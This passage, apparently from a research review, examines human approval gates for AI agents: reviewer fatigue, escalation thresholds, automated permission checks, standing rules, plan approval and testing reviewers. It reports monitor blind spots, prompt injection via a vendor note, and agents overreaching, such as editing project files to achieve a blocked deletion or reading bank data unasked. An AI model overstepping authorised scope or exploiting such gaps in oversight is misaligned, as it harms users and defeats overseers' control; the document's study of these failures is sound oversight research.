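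The type of complexity could also matter. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system for dangerous readings. They performed worse when they had to compare raw numbers with memorised limits instead of reading gauges with marked danger zones. This made every reading harder to interpret, whereas the medical students had more items to check but could look each one up in the same way. An experiment on approval gates would need to vary the number of items separately from the work needed to check each one.

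### An easy cue in place of a hard one

Alerts had a clearer effect than complexity on what students looked at. Students without alerts spent 34% of their time on references, compared with 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct. Students were also less likely to open the reference for the dangerous medicine when the software had wrongly failed to flag it. They seem to have taken the missing alert as a sign that the medicine was safe.

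In the prescribing experiment, some students appear to have relied on a single cue instead of searching for evidence, which is closer to a strategy switch than anything complexity produced. They did this because an easy cue had become available, and they did it in simple cases as well as complex ones. Reviewers at an approval gate could come to rely in the same way on the agent's description of a command, a passing test or a green check mark. Complexity might still make such a cue more tempting, but the experiment found no sign of that.

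In the prescribing experiment, students who skipped the relevant reference were generally more likely to make mistakes. Lyell and colleagues report that in earlier simulations of process control, people who inspected less of the data that could verify an aid's diagnosis were also more likely to follow a wrong one. But 35% of students without alerts, and 46% of those with wrong alerts, missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the reference that would have revealed it.

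Other researchers have seen the same thing and call it "looking but not seeing". Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that people who rely on automation devote less mental effort to the information they check, so they look at it without taking in what it means. The medical students fit this account, because those who missed the dangerous medicine experienced less mental load than those who caught it. This suggests they were making too little effort rather than being overwhelmed.

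A log showing that a reviewer opened the right file is therefore weak evidence that she used what was in it. In such a log, the five programmers who had proof of a defect on their screens but didn't recognise it would have looked as diligent as those who found the defect.

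## How many actions to send to a human reviewer

A reviewer who receives 100 approval requests an hour has 36 seconds for each, if she does nothing else. If a request takes three minutes to check properly, she can check only 20 an hour. She has to leave the other 80 unread or give every request a fifth of the time it needs. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for proper review as:

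number of items × time needed per item ≤ reviewer time available

Here the left side is 300 minutes and the right side is 60. A team in this position can add reviewers, make requests quicker to check, or lower the escalation rate, which is the share of an agent's actions that goes to a human reviewer. With a lower escalation rate, reviewers check fewer actions but could still catch more problems, if every extra request makes them less careful with the ones that follow.

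### A model of an overloaded reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off for a programming agent. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to one reviewer. Her reliability, which is her chance of stopping a dangerous action, is:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

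Here l is the number of reviews she has done and C is her capacity. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the lowest reliability, r_min, at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action she sees in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, reaching 50% after 50 reviews and its minimum of 20% after 65.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because an overloaded reviewer approves it. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

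| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

It is best to send a reviewer with a capacity of 25 only 80 of the 125 actions. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions then get through, compared with 47 if she reviews everything. If she never tired, she would catch every dangerous action by reviewing all 125.

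The result depends on the reliability curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. The 125 actions also differ from most real requests, which are harmless. Turan chose many of the actions because they were ambiguous or disguised, and labelled two-thirds of the 125 dangerous.

Turan labelled the actions alone, then used three language-model personas to test how far other reviewers might disagree. The personas agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

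Turan acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume a reviewer starts out perfect. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's reviewer catches 20% at her worst, more than those testers caught early in a session.

The model also implies that the order of requests matters as much as their number. Each review makes the reviewer less reliable only on later ones, so harmless requests cause her to miss dangerous ones only when they come first. If she could review the 80 riskiest actions and then the other 45, she would catch at least as many dangerous actions as by stopping at 80. But she usually can't choose the order, because an agent's requests arrive one at a time and the agent can't continue until it has an answer.

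### A comparison using measured catch rates

The testers' results can replace Turan's assumed curve in a simple example. Suppose that an agent proposes 200 actions in a session, and that harmful ones are equally likely at any point. The reviewer catches 17% of the harmful actions in her first 50 requests and 5% of those that come later. If she reviews all 200, she catches:

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

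Now suppose a filter selects 50 actions for her, including 90% of the harmful ones. She then catches 90% × 17% = 15.3% of all harmful actions, nearly twice as many as before, with a quarter of the reviews.

This advantage depends on the quality of the filter:

| Share of harmful actions that the filter includes in the 50 | Share of all harmful actions she catches |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17.0% |
| 90% | 15.3% |
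| 70% | 11.9% |
| 47% | 8.0% |
| 25% (same as choosing at random) | 4.3% |

The break-even point is about 47%. With a worse filter, she would catch more by reviewing everything. A filter can therefore be clearly better than chance and still make review less effective.

A team might send her 100 actions instead of 50 to allow for the filter's mistakes. Her average catch rate would then fall to 11%, so she would catch 11% of all harmful actions only if the filter included every one. The 100 actions would have to include 73% of all harmful actions for her to match the 8% she would catch by reviewing everything.

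The most important assumption is that her catch rate falls because of the number of requests. The 17% and 5% come from different testers, and the late group may have included more people who click quickly. In that case, sending her fewer requests wouldn't raise her catch rate. If her catch rate were 13.6% throughout, the testers' overall average, she would catch 13.6% of harmful actions by reviewing everything and 12.2% with the filter.

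The example also has her catch rate drop suddenly after 50 requests. If it instead fell steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50, she would catch 6.5% by reviewing everything and 9.9% with the filter. The break-even point would rise to about 59%.

Other simplifications make the filter look less useful than it might be. If the 200 requests arrive over two hours, she has 36 seconds for each, but if the filter sends her only 50, she has almost two and a half minutes. If two of the 200 are harmful, the filter also raises the share of harmful actions among those she sees from 1% to 3.6%, and the research on rare targets suggests that she would then miss fewer of them.

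Even with the 90% filter, about 85% of harmful actions get through. Four reviewers with 50 requests each would catch slightly more, 17%, but would need four times as much staff time. Blocking all 50 of the selected actions would stop 90% of the harmful ones, but it would also stop about 48 good ones. A filter this good would therefore be more useful for blocking actions than for choosing what to show a reviewer who misses five in six harmful actions, unless mistaken blocks do serious harm.

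### Choosing which cases people should see

Researchers use the term "learning to defer" for the general problem of teaching an AI system when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person. Ideally, the system passes along the cases that a person would decide better. A system's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of whether it can do this.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Each agent stated how confident it was in its answer, and the researchers calculated what share of the answers, starting with the least confident, a clinician would have to review for the whole system to reach 76% reliability. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

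Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one would have the higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Guessing would give 50%. Another agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated only five different levels of confidence, so no usable threshold met the requirement and a person had to review all its cases.

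No clinicians took part in these reviews. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, however many cases they received. GPT-5.4 would have missed the target if reviewers had been right less than 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they had been right less than 67.7% of the time. Better case selection can therefore leave more room for reviewers' mistakes as well as reduce their work.

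Other methods account for how much work each reviewer can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for reviewing possible bank fraud. DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case. It then assigns a whole batch, such as a day's cases, to minimise expected errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. It can give missing a fraud more weight than wrongly rejecting a customer.

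In tests with nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, though in one of the six scenarios it was not reliably better than random assignment. DeCCaF can limit how many cases an analyst receives, but it assumes she performs the same on her hundredth case as on her first, so it can't account for a decline before she reaches her limit.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for the decline in a person's accuracy as she handles more cases. It decides who should handle each new case based on the case itself and the number of cases the person has already handled. In the simulation, a person's accuracy first rises as she warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. The designers also set upper and lower limits on the share of cases that people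 receive.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on image classification and averaged its accuracy over different divisions of work between people and AI. They compared it with four other methods, and the table shows the best of those four for each pattern of fatigue. None of the methods was trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
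| Stays accurate | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Tires normally | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Tires quickly | 71.7% | 67.5% |

FALCON's lead was largest when people's accuracy changed during the session. When people stayed accurate, splitting the work between people and AI was no better than giving it all to whichever was more accurate. The filter in the worked example likewise has no advantage if the reviewer's catch rate stays the same.

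There is little evidence about real people. FALCON still did better than the other methods when Zhang and colleagues used one fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But the people in this test were also simulated, and the simulation assumed that every case tired them equally and that they could not recover within a session. A reviewer of agent actions may find checking one unfamiliar script more tiring than checking 20 test runs.

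A threshold could also depend on how many requests are waiting. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study social networks where AI selects posts for human review. Facebook, for example, reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. A fixed threshold can send reviewers too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post for review only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to AI is greater than the estimated harm of making the queue longer.

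They prove that this rule's average loss relative to a benchmark with the same human capacity grows no faster than the square root of the time a post stays relevant. With AI alone or people alone, the loss can grow in proportion to that time. Their model assumes that human reviewers are always right, so a long queue delays reviews but doesn't make them less accurate.

Waiting is safer at an approval gate than in content moderation, because a proposed action can't do damage while it waits for review, as a harmful post can. But a long queue delays useful work and pressures the reviewer to hurry. Raising the threshold for review relieves both problems by letting more actions run unreviewed, while slowing the agent down keeps every action under review.

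### Limits on review load

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that organisations set a maximum number of reviews per person in a given period, with a separate maximum for each level of risk. If requests exceeded the limit, the system would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

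They also recommend sorting actions by risk so that reviewers get fewer requests. Automated rules could handle minor, reversible actions, while people would review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, or that affect the outside world.

Reid and colleagues don't give a number for the limit, which probably varies with the work and the reviewer. They do suggest a test that could help an organisation find it. Someone takes plenty of time to work out the correct answers for a set of past actions, then compares these with what reviewers catch under their normal load. By repeating the test at several loads, the organisation could set the limit just below the point where reviewers start to miss more. It would need to run the test many times at each load to rule out luck.

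The organisation would also have to account for how much work each request takes to review, because some take far more than others. Naito proposes limiting the total work of review, estimated from features that a computer can count, such as the number of pages and claims in a patent application. This avoids having to judge the content to estimate the work, which would use up the time the limit is meant to protect if a person did it, and introduce new errors if an AI did it.

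Counting would work less well for shell commands, because a short one such as `python3 setup.py` can run a long script. A count would have to include the files a command runs, some of which may not be available until the command downloads them.

Adding reviewers may only postpone the problem. Naito shows that if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year and staff numbers grow by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds what the staff can do. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff with no other hiring delays this by 2.6 years. Naito's argument is theoretical and concerns patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people submit. A company can choose how many agents it runs, so it could avoid this by adding agents only as fast as it adds review capacity. People can also deliberately increase a reviewer's load.

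### What a person never sees

The main objection to lowering the escalation rate is that a reviewer can't catch an action she never sees. In the worked example, the 90% filter keeps a tenth of the harmful actions from her. If she reviewed everything, she would catch about 8% of these, or less than 1% of all the harmful actions. That loss seems small compared with nearly doubling the total number of harmful actions she catches.

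But a filter's mistakes may be systematic. Suppose an agent makes the same kind of harmful mistake 20 times over several months. If reviewers see every action and have an independent 8% chance of catching the mistake each time, they have an 81% chance of catching it at least once. They could then add a rule against it. If the filter always classes the mistake as safe, reviewers never catch it in review, even though the filter catches more harmful actions on average.

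In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate in real use, but Ji and colleagues point out that the tasks in their study were very different.

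Part of the gap arose because the check never evaluated edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When an agent couldn't use the expected command to clean up old material, it often edited files to get the same effect. On these clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

The check also did poorly on the 160 actions it did evaluate. It flagged about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its flags were no more informative than chance. A filter this poor would fall well below the break-even point in the worked example, and a reviewer would catch more by reviewing every action.

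A filter built on a model similar to the agent's may be especially likely to miss the agent's mistakes because, as Reid and colleagues warn, an AI evaluator's errors can be correlated with those of the system it evaluates. Anthropic's human testers caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed, so reviewers may not catch many of the mistakes a filter misses, even if they see every action it allows.

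The filter's errors can also stay hidden because nobody checks the actions it lets through. Lykouris and Weng therefore send some posts to reviewers mainly so that the system can learn from the answers. They allow only one such post in the queue at a time to keep these extra reviews from using too much of the reviewers' capacity. Alves and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some cases to each analyst, partly because an analyst who always receives the hardest cases will seem worse than the others.

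A company could do something similar by having someone carefully check a random sample of the actions that ran without review. Suppose this person checks one in 30 and recognises 80% of the harmful actions in the sample. If the agent makes the same harmful mistake 20 times, the person has about a 42% chance of catching it at least once. That is well below the 81% from reviewing everything, but it takes far fewer reviews, and no agent has to wait for them. Because the sampled actions have already run, the check can only prevent the agent from repeating the mistake.

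## Changes to approval gates and what they did to review

The case for sending people fewer approval requests is strongest if they review the remaining ones more carefully, but few experiments have tested whether they do. One relevant experiment, Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of deciding what an assistant may do.

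### Rules that users set in advance

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. In one, the assistant read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

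One group approved or rejected every action. A second group had an automated check, based on judgments Claude Sonnet 5 had made beforehand. The check let eight actions run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

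| | Approve every action | Automated check | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People set a standing "never" rule before any queue has built up, and no benefit can outweigh it, so it should protect them from their own haste later. Few participants used it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the prompt appears. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

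After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. Participants who used the rules still felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

Having fewer prompts was not enough to restore scrutiny. The group with standing rules saw 10 or 11 prompts, yet approved more overreach than the group that saw 18. Its approval rate was the highest of the three groups for each of the seven actions. For example, 74% of its members who saw a request to read private messages approved it, compared with 35% of those who were asked to approve every action.

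Yan treats this comparison of approval rates as exploratory because the groups didn't see the same selection of requests. Someone with a "never" rule for spending saw no requests to spend, and people who choose "never" would probably have refused them. Leaving out those refusals raises the approval rate even if nobody has become less careful.

But this selection can't explain the whole gap. The rules dealt with 46 of the group's 245 overreach actions without a prompt. If participants had been shown all 46 and refused them, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve each action. Perhaps people who had written their own rules took a prompt as a sign that the system was protecting them, but the experiment can't show why they approved more.

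The automated check gives a cleaner test because everyone in that group saw all seven overreach actions. Removing eight necessary actions from the list didn't make people stricter. They approved 46.1% of the overreach actions, and the difference from 40.3% could easily be due to chance. They spent about 12 seconds per prompt instead of 8, possibly because they read more carefully, or only because overreach takes longer to think about than routine actions.

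These results are evidence against the idea that shortening the list is enough to make people review more carefully. They are weaker evidence about a reviewer who goes from 200 requests to 50. Bad actions made up 7 of 18 prompts for one group and 7 of 10 for another, so participants had little chance to get into the habit of assuming requests were fine. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case a shorter list could not have restored any attention. Some approvals of overreach were also reasonable. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

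Another weakness of standing rules is that people may not foresee what the rules permit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a 16-person study of a system that reuses an approval only within set limits. Afterwards, participants read four scenarios in which choosing "Always Allow" had let an agent do something more serious than the action originally approved. In each scenario, most said they hadn't expected this, and the median concern rating was 5 out of 5.

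Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one recipient if the user always approves them. Nobody in the experiment tried this. Such a rule would turn careless approvals into permanent permission unless the user examined the proposed rule more closely than the requests it was based on.

### Automated checks that replace most prompts

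Automated checks go further than standing rules because they judge each action separately. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses such a check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

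Auto mode adds review for some users because it sets aside very broad standing rules, so actions that used to run unseen now go through the check. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands.

Much of the evidence on auto mode comes from Anthropic or from firms working with it, including the vendor whose testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work and suggested improvements to the check. After Anthropic made changes, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across two sets of attacks, one of which Anthropic never saw.

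Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make an agent harm its user. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

It is hard to tell from the comparison how much auto mode itself contributed, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the check. In Codex, by contrast, the attack success rate was more than two-thirds lower with Auto-review than with full access.

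Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap could come partly from the kind of work, and not only from the quality of the review, because people may choose manual approval when the work is riskier. Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes to production systems, and one engineer in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) checks each action by hand when a session touches his company's live infrastructure.

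None of these tests measured how carefully people review the few requests they still get. The closest evidence is Yan's group with an automated check, which showed no improvement. Although there are fewer requests, longer runs could make each one harder to judge. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once. When an agent asks for approval, he has to work out what it has been doing before he can judge the request.

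Once monitors filter what people see, human review can shrink to a tiny fraction of flagged cases. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. At that ratio, even perfect reviewers would catch few problems unless the monitors ranked the flagged cases very well.

### Approving a plan before the work starts

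A plan replaces many small requests with one large one, so it lowers volume and raises complexity. The reviewer also sees it before the agent has done most of the work. In the branch example, the developer would have learned from the plan "Delete old branches from the team's server" that the agent didn't mean her own machine, but she wouldn't have learned that one of the branches was her colleague's, because the agent hadn't listed them yet.

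*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general: someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. A plan also can't reveal an attack that begins after approval. In the invoice case, a plan to reconcile the invoices and send the auditor the totals is what the user wanted, and the hidden instructions reach the agent only when it opens the vendor's note.

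Plan approval is therefore better at catching misunderstandings than bad execution. It would protect against more if software compared each later action with the approved plan and sent any that differed back to the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend tying approval of a single action to the exact command and checking again if its details change.

Reviewers may also rely on the plan too heavily. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Developers may understand a plan better if they helped write it, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies helping to write the plan as a form of oversight in its own right.

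No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared plan approval with action-by-action approval on the same harmful tasks. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than individual commands, but they may be rejecting the two for different kinds of fault. People who are shown a plan also don't always read it first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people were observed reviewing an AI's plan along with the draft it had written. Four read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft, and three looked at the plan only when they needed it.

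### Prompts that show consequences

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the conventional prompt approved more than half of the malicious requests. Three other groups of 20 saw the same kinds of request with more information. The first also saw the exact details of the action. The second saw those details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The third saw the same facts as the log, arranged around the action's consequence.

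For the invoice case, this consequence prompt shows the user's restriction, "summary totals only", and a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. It highlights the events that support the statement so the reviewer can check them, but it doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the restriction.

| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
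|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

(As before, the values of d′ and c are rough.)

People with more information were both better at telling bad requests from good ones and less inclined to approve. If the group with the short description had become as wary as the group with the consequence prompt, but no better at telling requests apart, it would have caught about 67% of malicious requests and rejected 21% of good ones. The group with the consequence prompt actually caught 76% and rejected 14%.

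Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Arranging them around the consequence lowered approval of malicious requests by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement made no difference when a violation depended on several linked steps, with each group approving 7 of 30 such requests.

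Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times, 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the consequence prompt. A company that improved its prompts without reducing their number could therefore rush its reviewers more. The experiment was too short to show whether reviewers would then stop reading the prompts.

The consequence prompt also depends on software that traces where each file came from, which detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test. When the software misses a violation, the reviewer may see a summary that is reassuring but incomplete. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries. This matters because the redesigned action records that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested seemed to make people more confident in their mistakes.

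A prompt could also show whether an action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues suggest stronger warnings or an additional confirmation when an action is hard to undo. Yan proposes letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. Both ideas would direct attention to the requests where a mistake would do the most harm, but no controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether showing reversibility changes what reviewers catch.

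### Making reviewers stop and think

Warnings don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, and security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check.

Unlike warnings, cognitive forcing functions require people to think before they can continue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples for reviewers of AI-written code, such as answering a question before seeing the agent's answer, or giving a reason based on evidence before accepting a risky change.

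The best-known experiment, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021, tested forcing functions on 199 people. Participants given forcing functions followed wrong AI suggestions less often than those who saw only explanations, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

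Ghosh and colleagues ran the most relevant recent experiment, in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Before judging the work, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

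People who had examined the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who had considered a changed step accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one on this measure, so neither exercise was reliably better than none, although the paper's abstract calls the assumptions exercise the most effective at reducing overreliance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to show a worse result for the assumptions group. Their odds of judging the work accurately were less than half the control group's (odds ratio 0.45). But in the same analysis, people judged faulty work more accurately than sound work, which is the reverse of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the assumptions exercise more than doubled the odds of an accurate judgement.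 Until someone checks the analysis, the experiment is hard to count as evidence for or against forced deliberation.

The effort-accuracy model may explain why the details of a forcing function matter. In the earlier example with invented numbers, weighing every cue had a net gain of 6.5 and a shortcut had a net gain of 7. A compulsory text box that takes everyone 1 unit of effort lowers these to 5.5 and 6, so the reviewer still takes the shortcut. Suppose she instead has to identify which of the branches belongs to someone else. If she has already weighed the cues, she can answer with almost no effort, but if she hasn't, she has to go and look. Weighing still has a net gain of 6.5, but the shortcut's falls to 6, so weighing is now the better choice.

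This advantage lasts only while reviewers have to read the request to pass the question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a forcing function may improve the average in an experiment and still teach experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. It also warns against adding such a step while keeping an already impossible deadline, which could leave reviewers less time for the most serious cases. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested forced deliberation at an approval gate over a long series of requests.

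### Testing reviewers with known bad actions

None of these changes guarantees good review, so an organisation also has to measure what its reviewers catch, which it can do by seeding test actions among the real requests. Reid and colleagues recommend this for companies that run several agents. Mitchell and colleagues add that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. Neither source measures how well these proposals would work at an approval gate.

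A short run of successes proves less than it appears to. Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 of her tests. If her true miss rate were m, the chance of this would be (1 − m)^20. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate for which that chance is 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

She might therefore miss about one bad action in seven and still have a perfect record. More tests narrow the range slowly:

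| Tests, all caught | Highest miss rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If a reviewer handles 50 requests a day and one request in 100 is a test, she needs 40 working days to get through 20 tests. Her overall result then combines tests from mornings and evenings, and from quiet and busy days. A company could pool results from many reviewers instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, like the one among Anthropic's testers, it would need roughly 100 tests early in sessions and another 100 late in them. Pooled results can show that review gets weaker, but not which reviewers are responsible.

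The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real dangers. Twenty versions of the same reckless deletion mostly test whether a reviewer recognises that deletion. None of the 720 attacks in the Trajectory Labs evaluation succeeded, which would put the upper limit at 0.4% if they were independent. But they were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and if the repeats add no information, the limit is about 4%.

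Tests can change the behaviour they measure. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, adding one harmful test request for every 100 real ones makes harmful requests about 11 times as common. Research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would then catch a larger share of them, especially if they learned the result of each test. That is a good reason to keep testing, but the measured catch rate wouldn't apply to a team that stopped. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the tests, so the company has to vary them. It should also include unusual but safe requests, because a reviewer who rejects anything unfamiliar would otherwise score well.

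### Reading times and rejection rates

Reading time is available for every request, so it can reveal a change in review sooner than tests can. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers whose reading time falls while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no longer on complex requests than on simple ones. They also suggest recording whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. This is closer to process tracing, because it shows whether reviewers still look for the cues that should matter.

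| Sign | What it can establish | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed test actions | She approved something she should have rejected | An unusually hard test or a brief lapse |
| Approval too fast to have read the request | She didn't read that request | She recognised an identical one |
| Gradual fall in reading time | She is spending less effort or working faster | Practice or simpler requests |
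| Low rejection rate | Very little by itself | Nearly all the requests were good |

A long reading time doesn't prove that a reviewer was careful, because a prompt can stay open while the reviewer answers email. Reviewers who know their employer is timing them may leave prompts open on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target, and that it can turn into workplace surveillance. Test actions are harder to game, because reviewers can do well on varied, realistic ones only by finding what is wrong with them.

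These signs are most useful together. A company could add tests where approvals are fast, then use the results to judge whether the speed comes from skill or neglect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that if records show people approving by reflex, the firm should classify the agent as largely autonomous, even if its settings require human approval.

### Human oversight under EU law

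Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it, among other things. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company has to check whether the postponement is in force. A formal approval step alone probably wouldn't meet the requirement, because a reviewer who lacks the information or time to judge a request isn't overseeing the system effectively. But Article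 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and reviewers who have everything they need to understand and stop an agent could still approve its actions without looking.
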